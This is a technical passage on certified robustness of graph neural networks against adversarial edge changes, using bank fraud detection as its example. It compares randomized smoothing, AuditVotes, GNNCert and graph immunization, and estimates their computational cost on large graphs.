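If $\phi(\mathcal{G})$ is a randomly damaged copy of the graph $\mathcal{G}$, the smoothed classifier for node $v$ is

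$$g(\mathcal{G})_v = \arg\max_y \Pr\left(f(\phi(\mathcal{G}))_v = y\right)$$

With $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_+ = 0$, every copy flags the suspicious account from the five-number example if it has made no false payments, whichever edges survive. If it has made false payments to two businesses with scores of −3, a copy flags it only when both false edges have been deleted, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of copies. That is a majority, so the smoothed model still flags the account, although using the plain average of −0.6 would miss it. The share falls to 51.2% with three false edges and 41.0% with four, so the model tolerates at most three. Scores of −3,000 would give the same result, because a deleted edge adds nothing to the average.

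### From a vote share to a number of edges

Votes are rarely unanimous. Suppose that at least 95% of the copies flag an account, again with $p_- = 0.8$ and no random additions, and that the attacker deletes $r$ edges. A random copy of the original graph has lost all $r$ of them anyway with probability $0.8^r$, and such copies look exactly like copies of the attacked graph. At worst, all the dissenting 5% are among them. The share that still flags the account is then at least

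$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^r}$$

If the attacker adds $r$ edges instead, a copy of the attacked graph loses all of them with probability $p_-^r = 0.8^r$ and then follows the same distribution as a copy of the original. Even if the classifier is wrong on every other copy, the share of correct votes is still at least $p \cdot p_-^r$.

| Edges changed | Share left after deletions | Share left after additions |
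|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 92.2% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 41.8% | 8.2% |

The same vote guarantees the prediction against ten deletions but only two additions. That is unfortunate, since most attacks add edges.

Random additions help with this because a false edge could then also have appeared by chance. With $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, a given false edge appears in 20% of the copies of the original graph and 40% of the copies of the attacked one. In the worst case, the 95% of votes that are correct on the original graph come from all the copies without the edge (80 points) and 15 of the 20 points with it. After the attack, copies without the edge make up 60% of the total and copies with it 40%, so at least 60 + (15/20) × 40 = 90% of the votes are still correct. For $r$ false edges, the calculation groups copies by how many of those edges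 they contain. With random additions, the guarantee covers 13 false edges instead of two.

The guarantee requires a lot of noise. At $p_+ = 0.2$, each of Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes gets about 560 random links in every copy and keeps about two of its own. Earlier methods flipped edges and non-edges at the same rate, and even a rate of 1% would give each node about 28 random links. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore set the probabilities of adding and deleting links separately.

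### A guarantee for any graph, and for wrong answers

The derivation uses only the vote on the current graph, not the training graph, and $f$ can be any classifier. When a new account arrives, the bank adds it to the graph, runs the vote and gets a certificate for that account. The noise can also apply to word features, or to edges and features together.

The bank usually sees an account only after it has made its false payments, so the bank has no clean graph to start from. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the certificate still helps because it covers every graph within the budget, including the unseen clean one. If deleting up to ten edges never changes the prediction, then adding up to ten false edges can't have changed it either. The larger deletion budget therefore applies to an attacker who adds edges.

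A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Plain averaging flags the earlier fraudulent account, which has a score of −0.5 and two genuine partners with scores of 1. With $p_- = 0.8$, however, 64% of the copies have lost both partners, and the model classifies the account as honest on those copies. The smoothed model is therefore wrong without any attack, yet its prediction is certified against one added or one deleted edge, because "honest" still gets 51.2% of the vote after the addition and 55% after the deletion.

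For this reason, papers report certified accuracy, which counts only nodes that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Certified accuracy still needs an inductive test, because a model that has memorised the test nodes gives the same answer on every damaged copy of the graph. It therefore gets certificates easily, just as a model that stores a copy of the clean graph easily gets perfect robust accuracy. Lai and colleagues note that most certified models for node classification had used the transductive setting.

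### Certified accuracy on withheld nodes

Gosch and colleagues smoothed their models with $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$ and tested them on Citeseer nodes that were absent from training. They used 100,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%.

| Model on Citeseer | Smoothed, no attack | Certified for 3 added edges | Certified for 5 deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN, adversarially trained on LR-BCD | 35.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
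| APPNP | 47.2% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| GPRGNN | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| ChebNetII | 62.9% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained on LR-BCD | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained on PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The GCN's certified accuracy is so low mainly because the smoothing noise degrades its predictions. The average Citeseer node has 3.6 links. Smoothing keeps about 1.4 of them and adds about 21 random ones, and a GCN averages over them all. Even without an attack, smoothing cuts its accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%. A graph attention network does worse, with no certified nodes at either budget. Soft-Median-GDC gives less weight to neighbours that look out of place, and the adversarially trained GPRGNN can rely more on the node itself, so the noise leaves most of their votes unchanged.

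These scores should be compared with those of a model that ignores edges, such as an MLP, because all its predictions are certified against any number of edge changes. One such model, the GCN without edges in the earlier comparison with GRN, scored 63.8% on Citeseer. Soft-Median-GDC's 62.0% is no better, though the splits differ. Only the adversarially trained GPRGNN scores clearly higher, and part of its lead may come from self-training.

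### AuditVotes: repairing the copies before the vote

If noise is what ruins the votes, the defender could remove some of it before classifying each copy. Lai and colleagues do this with AuditVotes. It scores every pair of nodes by how likely their features make a link, then rewires each noisy copy $A$:

$$A' = A \circ (I > \tau) + (A = 0) \circ (I > \xi)$$

Here $I$ contains the scores, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and each comparison gives 1 where it is true and 0 elsewhere. An existing edge stays if its score is above $\tau$, and a missing edge is added if its score is above $\xi$. AuditVotes sets both thresholds from an estimate of how many edges the noise added and removed.

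There are three versions of the score. JacAug uses the Jaccard similarity of the word lists. FAEAug runs each node's features through a small neural network and compares the outputs. SimAug takes the cosine similarity under several learned weightings of the features and averages the results:

$$S_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \cos\left(w_q \circ x_u,\; w_q \circ x_v\right)$$

FAEAug and SimAug learn from the edges of the training graph, but all three methods score a pair of nodes using only their features, so they can score a new node's links without retraining. The proof still holds with the rewiring because the rewiring counts as part of $f$, which can be any classifier.

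Lai and colleagues tested this on withheld nodes, with a GCN as the base classifier and 10,000 copies per graph. They used $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$ against additions, and $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 0.8$ against deletions.

| Graph and attack | Plain smoothing, no attack | Plain smoothing, certified for 20 edges | With SimAug, no attack | With SimAug, certified for 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
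| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| PubMed, additions | out of memory | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1% | 48.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| PubMed, deletions | 78.8% | 58.7% | 80.0% | 66.2% |

The paper's headline result is that AuditVotes improves both clean and certified accuracy on Cora-ML by more than 400%. The baseline is a model with 14.0% accuracy, about what random guessing gives with seven topics. The deletion results are a fairer comparison because plain smoothing works there. SimAug adds 7 to 13 points of certified accuracy at 20 deletions and slightly raises accuracy without an attack.

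The flat results for additions are suspicious for a different reason. On Citeseer, the guarantee against 20 false edges causes no loss of accuracy to three decimal places. The rewiring formula suggests an explanation. If $\xi$ is above $\tau$, AuditVotes links every pair that scores above $\xi$ and separates every pair that scores below $\tau$, so the original edges matter only for pairs in between. On Citeseer, the share of links that join nodes of the same class rises from 0.80 in the original graph to 0.90 after SimAug's repair, so SimAug is evidently building a tidier graph from the features rather than recovering the original.

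This may still be useful, since 70.9% on Citeseer is better than the 63.8% of the model without edges. But a GCN on a graph built entirely from features would be certified against any number of false edges without a vote, and Lai and colleagues don't include this baseline. The edge certificates also don't cover a new account with a false profile.

The paper also tests FAEAug on two money-laundering graphs. On T-Finance, a real transaction network, FAEAug's certified accuracy is 86.8% at every budget from 0 to 30 added edges, while plain smoothing falls from 36.8% to 15.5%. On AMLSim, a simulated network, FAEAug declines from 75.5% to 74.2%, while plain smoothing stays at 50.9%. These results are the closest to the bank's problem, but we can't tell from accuracy how many illicit accounts the model caught, because when most accounts are honest, a model can score well by classifying nearly all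 of them as honest.

### The confidence filter and a gap in its proof

The second component of AuditVotes discards votes that the classifier casts with low confidence. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for deletions and 0.2 for additions. On Citeseer, the filter alone raises the reported certified accuracy of plain smoothing at 20 deletions from 51.7% to 61.3%. Lai and colleagues present a theorem that any filter preserves the guarantee as long as it depends only on the damaged copy.

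A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose there are 1,000 copies with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, and the attacker may add one false edge. In the original graph, 800 copies lack this edge and 200 contain it by chance. Suppose also that the classifier flags the account exactly when the edge is missing. The filter keeps all votes from copies with the edge but only 60% of the others, chosen according to an unrelated part of the graph. That leaves 480 votes for flagging and 200 against, so 71% are for flagging. By the theorem's formula, at least 53% of the votes will still be for flagging after the attack, so the prediction gets a certificate. But the attacked graph gives 600 copies without the edge and 400 with it. The filter then keeps 360 votes for flagging and 400 against, so the account is not flagged.

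The proof wrongly assumes that the filter doesn't change how often each kind of copy occurs among the remaining votes. A confidence filter could easily change this, since a false edge can make the classifier more or less confident. A safe alternative would measure the kept votes as shares of all copies, including the discarded ones. Here the shares are 48% and 20% before the attack and, in the worst case, 36% and 40% after it, so the defender would correctly issue no certificate. The filtered results may still hold for many nodes, but they aren't proven, so the table above leaves them out.

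### Splitting the graph instead of damaging it

Another kind of certificate involves no chance at all. GNNCert, as Lai and colleagues describe it, assigns each edge to one of $T$ groups by a fixed rule based on the identities of its two nodes. Each group forms a subgraph, the classifier runs on each of them, and the majority wins. An added or deleted edge belongs to one group only, so it can change one vote. If the winning class has $N_A$ votes and the runner-up $N_B$, no $r$ changes can overturn the result as long as

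$$N_A - N_B > 2r$$

With 20 groups and a vote of 18 to 2, up to seven changes cannot alter the prediction. On Cora-ML nodes withheld from training, GNNCert had an accuracy of 68.3% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 65.1% for seven changes. Adding SimAug raised these to 77.0% and 74.2%. For ten changes, certified accuracy falls below 7% with or without SimAug, because ten changes can turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

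This method also loses most of the graph structure. With twenty groups, each Cora-ML node has an average of 0.28 links per subgraph, so most votes come from the node's own features.

AGNNCert extended GNNCert in 2025 to inserted and deleted nodes, which matters for injection attacks. Smoothing by edge deletion is weak against these attacks because an injected node becomes harmless only in copies where all of its links are deleted. With a 95% vote and $p_- = 0.8$, the guarantee covers two links in total. One version of AGNNCert divides the nodes instead of the edges, so a malicious node affects only one subgraph however many links it has. On Amazon2M, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, that version has a certified accuracy of 83.5% at a budget of 30, the same as without an attack. The edge version falls from 84.2% to 83.0%. Its 100 groups leave an average node with half a link per subgraph, so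 features must account for most of this accuracy too.

In 2022, Scholten and colleagues proposed a message-interception certificate that covers an attacker who controls whole nodes and can give them any features. Those features can affect the target only through messages, and random deletions intercept some of them. Suppose a one-layer model flags an account in 95% of copies with deletion probability $p_- = 0.8$, and two of the account's partners are corrupt. At least one corrupt message gets through in 36% of copies, so at least 59% of the vote is safe. With three corrupt partners, the safe share drops to 46%, which is less than half, and the guarantee fails. Like smoothing, the certificate needs only the graph at hand, so it extends to new nodes.

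All these certificates hold only if the model's weights are fixed, so none covers poisoning. A defender can extend the voting idea by training a separate model on each part of the training graph, so that a poisoned edge affects only one model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) addresses poisoning.

### Immunising one particular graph

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*, restrict the attacker and leave the model unchanged. They assume the defender can protect some node pairs, or all the connections of some nodes, from any change. A bank might do this by blocking new links to key accounts. The defender must then choose which pairs or nodes to protect.

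They use a model that mixes each node's feature-based scores $H$ by personalised PageRank. For this model, an existing method can find the worst attack within a budget. Node $t$ with class $y$ has a certificate if its score stays ahead of every other class $k$ on the worst graph:

$$\min_{k \ne y}\; \min_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\; \pi_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}(t)\left(H_{:,y} - H_{:,k}\right) > 0$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}(t)$ is the node's row of PageRank weights on the attacked graph. The defender protects the pairs or nodes that raise the sum of these worst-case margins over the whole graph. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the algorithm for pairs repeatedly follows the gradient and picks the pairs with the largest effect.

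On Karate Club, protecting two edges gave four more nodes a certificate, and protecting two nodes gave eleven more. On Reddit, protecting 5% of the nodes raised the share of certified nodes by 294%. Accuracy on the clean graph stays the same because neither the model nor the graph changes.

However, the protection is chosen to maximise the margins of nodes already in the graph, and a new account may depend on unprotected neighbours. The defender can recompute the new node's margin with the existing protection in place, but it isn't guaranteed to be positive. Protecting whole nodes also blocks honest newcomers. Tao and colleagues intend to stop malicious nodes from linking to the protected ones, but a filter can't tell in advance whether a new account is malicious or honest. In a payment network, the protected accounts could not take on new customers.

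### Certified budgets beside real attacks

Three added edges amount to 0.08% of the edges in Citeseer. An LR-BCD attack at 25% makes about 94 changes to that graph, and the injection attacks in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* add as many as 1,200 edges to Cora. The smoothing certificates apply to the total number of changes in the graph, so if an attacker makes 94 changes, a three-edge guarantee no longer covers any node, even those he hasn't touched.

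The comparison is more favorable for attacks on a single account. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changed edges per target, and three false edges nearly match the 3.6 links of an average Citeseer node. A fraudster hiding one new account may well stay within that budget. AuditVotes reports certificates for up to 48 added edges on Cora-ML, though at noise levels where predictions depend mostly on node features.

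The budgets for feature changes are also small. Bojchevski and colleagues found that a smoothed GCN's predictions on Cora-ML withstood an average of about 10 to 13 deleted words, or three to five added ones, depending on the noise. These limits also apply to the total changes across the graph. An average paper in Cora-ML has about 50 listed words. The text attack that Lei and colleagues tested rewrites a node's entire text, far more than any of these guarantees cover.

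## What do these defences cost as the graph grows?

Running a model 100,000 times to certify its predictions is practical on a graph the size of Cora, but may not be on a bank's payment network. A defence needs memory, as well as computation for training, for each prediction and for updates when nodes arrive. All four requirements depend mainly on whether the defence processes only existing edges or every pair of nodes that could be linked. If a graph doubles in size and its nodes keep the same number of links, the number of edges doubles but the number of pairs quadruples.

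### Edges and pairs

The arXiv citation graph has 169,343 nodes and 1,166,243 edges. A dense adjacency matrix holds one number for every ordered pair of nodes, and at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number it takes up

$$169{,}343^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 115 \text{ GB}$$

A sparse matrix stores only the real edges. With two entries per edge, one for each direction, and 12 bytes per entry, it needs 28 MB, about 4,000 times less than a dense matrix.

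An ordinary GCN needs only the sparse version. For $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and layers of widths $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_K$, one pass takes about

$$n\sum_{l=0}^{K-1} d_l d_{l+1} + (2m + n)\sum_{l=1}^{K} d_l$$

multiplications. The first sum applies the weights and the second passes the messages. For this graph, Gosch and colleagues use a GCN with three layers and 256 hidden units. With 128 features and 40 classes, the weights take 18.4 billion multiplications and the messages 1.4 billion, or about 20 billion together. Such counts show how the work grows, but they don't translate directly into seconds, because fetching scattered neighbours from memory is slow.

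### Matrices with an entry for every pair

ProGNN learns an edge weight for each pair of nodes, so on the arXiv graph it needs 115 GB for the matrix of weights and another 115 GB for the gradient. It also decomposes the matrix repeatedly during training, and the time for a full decomposition grows with $n^3$. The arXiv graph has 62.5 times as many nodes as Cora, so each decomposition takes about 245,000 times as much work. If a decomposition took one second on Cora, it would take about 68 hours on arXiv.

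KCES requires no training, but its formula as written involves inverting a matrix of the same size. When a node arrives, the defender can update the inverse with about $n^2$ operations instead of the roughly $n^3$ needed to recompute it. The update takes about 29 billion operations, not many more than a GCN pass, so memory is the bigger obstacle.

SVD-GCN ran out of memory on this graph in Lee and Park's experiments, although its method doesn't strictly require a dense matrix. The 50 strongest patterns fit into 68 MB if the program stores them as separate vectors. Multiplying them out into one matrix brings back the 115 GB, which is probably what happened. A program can avoid this by applying the patterns to the node representations one after another:

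$$A_r H = U\left(\Sigma\left(V^\top H\right)\right)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the pattern vectors and $\Sigma$ their strengths. The work then grows with $n \times r$.

### Filters and robust averages

A similarity filter makes one comparison per edge. With 128 features, that comes to 149 million multiplications on the arXiv graph, less than 1% of a GCN pass. GNNGuard repeats the comparison at every layer and needs about 750 million, still under 4%. This advantage can be lost if the code computes the similarity of all pairs of nodes before looking up the linked ones.

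Elastic GNN and RUNG pass messages along the edges in several rounds. Ten rounds with 40 classes take about a billion multiplications. Soft-Median-GDC keeps only the 64 strongest connections of each node, which take up only about 130 MB. But calculating its PageRank weights exactly requires inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, so a large graph needs an approximation that explores only the area around each node.

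### Forty attack steps for every update

Adversarial training adds most of its computation before the model goes into use. With 20 attack steps on the training graph, 20 on the validation nodes and one weight update, each round of Gosch and colleagues' method takes 41 forward-backward passes, plus one forward pass to measure the validation loss. A round of ordinary training takes one forward-backward pass and one forward pass for validation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, adversarial training multiplies the total by about 31.

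The older form of adversarial training, which treats every pair of nodes as a variable, needs too much memory to use on the arXiv graph. Gosch and colleagues say it would require multiple terabytes, because the program has to store gradients and intermediate results as well as the matrix itself. Training with LR-BCD took less than 20 GB and about 10 seconds per round on a V100 graphics card. At that speed, the limit of 3,000 rounds would take just over eight hours. Training takes at least about half an hour, because it stops early only after 200 rounds without improvement.

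Sorting LR-BCD's block of $b$ pairs takes on the order of $b \log b$ steps. For the blocks of 3 million pairs used in the test attacks, this is about 65 million steps, which is negligible compared with a pass through the model.

Working in blocks, however, limits how many node pairs an attack can consider. The arXiv graph has 14.3 billion possible pairs, so one block covers about one pair in 4,800. Even if no pair were repeated, 400 attack steps would reach only 8% of them. On Cora-ML, a block of 500,000 covers one pair in eight. Attacks on the arXiv graph may therefore miss many of the most harmful edges, in both training and testing.

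None of this affects the finished model. A GPRGNN with 256 hidden units takes about 8 billion multiplications to classify the whole arXiv graph. This is less than half as many as the three-layer GCN takes, because the GPRGNN passes messages only after reducing each node to 40 class scores.

### Repairing and voting at every prediction

A purifier adds computation and memory use every time a graph is classified. GPR-GAE repairs a graph in up to five passes, and the computation and memory this takes grow with the number of edges. During training, it scores 2.5 times as many edges as the graph has, which is about 2.9 million scored edges for this graph.

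Randomised smoothing needs no special training, but its cost grows with the number of damaged copies. Fewer copies prove less, even when every copy gives the same answer. After $S$ unanimous votes, the lower bound on the winning class's share at 95% confidence is $p = 0.05^{1/S}$. For a deletion probability of 0.8, the earlier formula then gives these guarantees:

| Copies | Lower bound on the vote | Deleted edges covered |
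|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 99.970% | 33 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 43 |

Each tenfold increase in work protects against about ten more deletions. Protecting against only a few changed edges takes far fewer copies.

Randomly adding links takes much more computation, because the number of added links grows with the number of node pairs. At an addition probability of 0.01, each copy of the arXiv graph gets 143 million false links, over 120 times the number of real links. A GCN pass then takes about nine times as many multiplications. At the probability of 0.2 that AuditVotes uses, each copy gets 2.9 billion false links.

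PubMed has only 19,717 nodes, but adding each missing link with probability 0.2 also gives it 39 million random links per copy. Storing a 64-number message in each direction along these links would take 20 GB, which may explain why plain smoothing ran out of memory on PubMed. AuditVotes has to score every pair of nodes to remove such links, but the scores depend only on node features, so it can compute them once and reuse them for all copies.

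The table shows how the main computational requirements grow, leaving out layer widths and the work of applying the weights at each node. $T$ is the number of attack steps per update, and $p_+$ is the probability of adding an edge.

| Defence | Training | Memory | Classifying the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGNN | $n^3$ per decomposition | $n^2$ | $m$, if the learned matrix is sparse |
| SVD-GCN | $rm$ per decomposition step | $nr$, or $n^2$ if multiplied out | $nr$ |
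| Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |
| Elastic GNN, RUNG | $m$ per round | $m$ | $m$ per round |
| Adversarial training with LR-BCD | $T(m + b)$ | $m + b$ | $m$ |
| GPR-GAE | $m$ | $m$ | up to $5m$, plus the classifier |
| Smoothing, deletions only | as for the base model | $m$ | $Sm$ |
| Smoothing with additions | as for the base model | $m + p_+n^2$ | $S(m + p_+n^2)$ |

### Neighbour sampling

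A bank usually has to classify one new account, not the entire graph. If GraphSAGE samples 25 neighbours of the account and 10 neighbours of each of those, it reads at most 1 + 25 + 250 = 276 nodes, however large the graph is. With 256 hidden units, the prediction takes about 1.8 million multiplications, about 1/11,000 of the number needed to run the three-layer GCN on the whole arXiv graph.

Without sampling, one link to a hub with 10,000 partners can bring all of them into the calculation. An attacker could use this to slow the system down. Sampling limits the work per account, even if the attacker links thousands of new accounts to one target.

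Similarity filters work with sampling, but filtering first can preserve more genuine neighbours. Suppose an account has 20 genuine neighbours and 80 false ones. A random sample of 25 contains about five genuine neighbours, and filtering after sampling can't add more. Filtering first takes 100 comparisons but leaves up to 20 genuine neighbours to sample from.

Median aggregation can also run on a sample of neighbours, but this makes it less robust. If 40 of an account's 100 neighbours are false, the genuine ones safely outnumber them in the full neighbourhood. In a random sample of 25, the false ones are in the majority about 12% of the time. Repeating the prediction with new samples and taking a vote reduces this risk but uses up some of the computation that sampling saved.

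Defences that use nodes many steps away benefit less. The average arXiv paper has about 14 links, so a neighbourhood can grow to tens of thousands of nodes within four steps. GRN uses nodes up to six steps away, GPRGNN up to ten, and GPR-GAE up to seven in each pass of its repair.

As a shortcut for GPRGNN, the defender can store the result of each diffusion step for the existing nodes (about 270 MB on the arXiv graph) and combine the stored values of a new node's neighbours. This ignores the new node's own effect on those neighbours, and the stored values go out of date as the graph changes.

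Smoothing with deletions can also be computed locally, since deleting edges never brings in distant nodes. Random additions rule out local computation. If each missing edge is added with probability 0.01, every node in the arXiv graph gets about 1,700 random neighbours, and nearly the whole graph is within two steps of it.

### Running a fixed model or refitting it

An adversarially trained model, a similarity filter and GPR-GAE need no new training when an account opens. The defender only has to run the model on the part of the graph around the account. The filter also needs one comparison per link, and GPR-GAE needs a new repair.

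With ProGNN, repairing the account's own links means optimising the enlarged matrix again. A bank would probably do this in batches, for example every night. An account opened in the morning would then go a day without that protection, and a fraudster may need only a few hours.

Frequent refitting also brings recent false links into the training data, which turns evasion attacks into poisoning attacks unless the bank checks the new links first or leaves recent accounts out of the training graph. A fixed model avoids this, but it gradually loses accuracy if customers change their behaviour, so the bank still has to retrain it occasionally.

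GRIMM needs extra computation and storage during training, when it records a trajectory for every edge. Storing all 256 values of a hidden layer would take about 1.2 GB per training round on the arXiv graph. In their motivating experiment, Liu and colleagues reduce each representation to a single number, which would lower this to about 5 MB. GRIMM runs in parallel with the protected model's training, which can shorten the wait if the bank has a spare processor but doesn't reduce the total work. After each repair, GRIMM also resets the weights to an earlier round, so some of the training has to be repeated.

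### Are GCN-based defences too slow?

When they introduce GRIMM, Liu and colleagues argue that large graphs need inductive models such as GraphSAGE, and that using a GCN-based defence instead takes too much time. They give no figure with this claim. It is true for a bank that classifies accounts one at a time and would have to run the new defence on the whole graph each time.

GraphSAGE can take more computation than a GCN when classifying many nodes at once, because a GCN computes each node's representation once per layer and shares it with all the neighbours. With the samples above, GraphSAGE would take about 300 billion multiplications to classify every arXiv paper separately, 15 times as many as one pass of the GCN. Processing nodes in batches lets GraphSAGE share some of this work. A GCN can also sample neighbours, as FastGCN showed, so a defender can use one without giving up sampling.

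How much a defence slows training seems to depend on what it adds to the GCN. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues compared the training speeds of several robust models on Cora, including SimP-GCN, which balances the graph's edges against the similarity of node features, and NoisyGCN, which adds random noise inside the network.

| Model on Cora | Training rounds per millisecond | Time per round relative to a GCN |
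|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.8 | 1 |
| EvenNet | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| NoisyGCN | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| ProGNN | 0.21 | 8.6 |
| SimP-GCN | 0.12 | 15 |
| STABLE | 0.10 | 18 |

A factor of 18 could be excessive, unlike a factor of two or three. The figure for ProGNN looks too favourable because it implies less than 5 milliseconds per round, and even a fast graphics card would need longer than that to fully decompose Cora's matrix. Most of the rounds counted probably update only the classifier. Cora is also too small to show the effect of $n^2$ memory or $n^3$ time, so the gap would widen on a larger graph.

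Ai and colleagues also propose two training schedules that add almost no computational overhead. Structural fine-tuning trains the model on node features alone and then adds the edges, while progressive structural training adds the edges gradually. On Cora, a GCN trained at 1.8 and 2.0 rounds per millisecond with these schedules, as fast as an ordinary GCN or slightly faster. On large graphs, structural fine-tuning more than doubled the training speed, which makes sense because training on features alone skips the message passing.

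Both schedules also improved robustness. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, they raised Jaccard-GCN's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0% and 81.2%. In these poisoning tests, the model trains on the attacked graph and then classifies nodes in that same graph. Training produces an ordinary set of weights, so classifying a new node takes no extra computation, but the tests don't show whether new nodes are any safer from attack.

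### What the 2026 benchmark could not run

Ngo and colleagues included the arXiv graph in their benchmark, with a limit of 120 hours on a cluster of A40 graphics cards with 44 GB of memory each. Within that limit, they could fully evaluate only two models, the undefended GCN and GraphSAGE, and only three of the seven attacks. Results for Nettack, FGA, PGD and GOttack are missing. They note that this graph is still small by industry standards.

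Their list of training runs on this graph includes none of the nine defences (GNNGuard, GRAND, Elastic GNN, RGCN, GCORN, RUNG, GARNET, Jaccard-GCN and NoisyGNN). The missing entries don't prove that all nine are too slow. Lee and Park ran a Jaccard filter on the same graph, and by the counts above, a well-written implementation of GNNGuard should run on it too.

Tuning accounts for part of the computation. The benchmark tries 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND, 1,296 for Elastic GNN, 48 for GNNGuard and 6 for Jaccard-GCN. If the runs were done one at a time on a single card, the 120 hours would allow 99 seconds per combination for GRAND, two and a half hours for GNNGuard and 20 hours for Jaccard-GCN. Time alone is therefore a plausible obstacle for GRAND but not for Jaccard-GCN. Across the whole benchmark, 354,501 of the 453,461 training runs (78%) were used to choose settings.

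A defence with many settings can take a lot of computation to tune, even if each run is fast. According to Ai and colleagues, the robust models they compared have at least two more settings than a GCN, while their own schedules add one. Trying five values for each extra setting multiplies the number of runs by at least 25 for those models and by 5 for the schedules.

The attacker's computation may not grow with the graph as the defender's does. SGA, one of the three attacks that finished, works on a small subgraph around its target. A fraudster hiding a single account can do the same, so the computation he needs depends on the account's surroundings rather than on how many customers the bank has.
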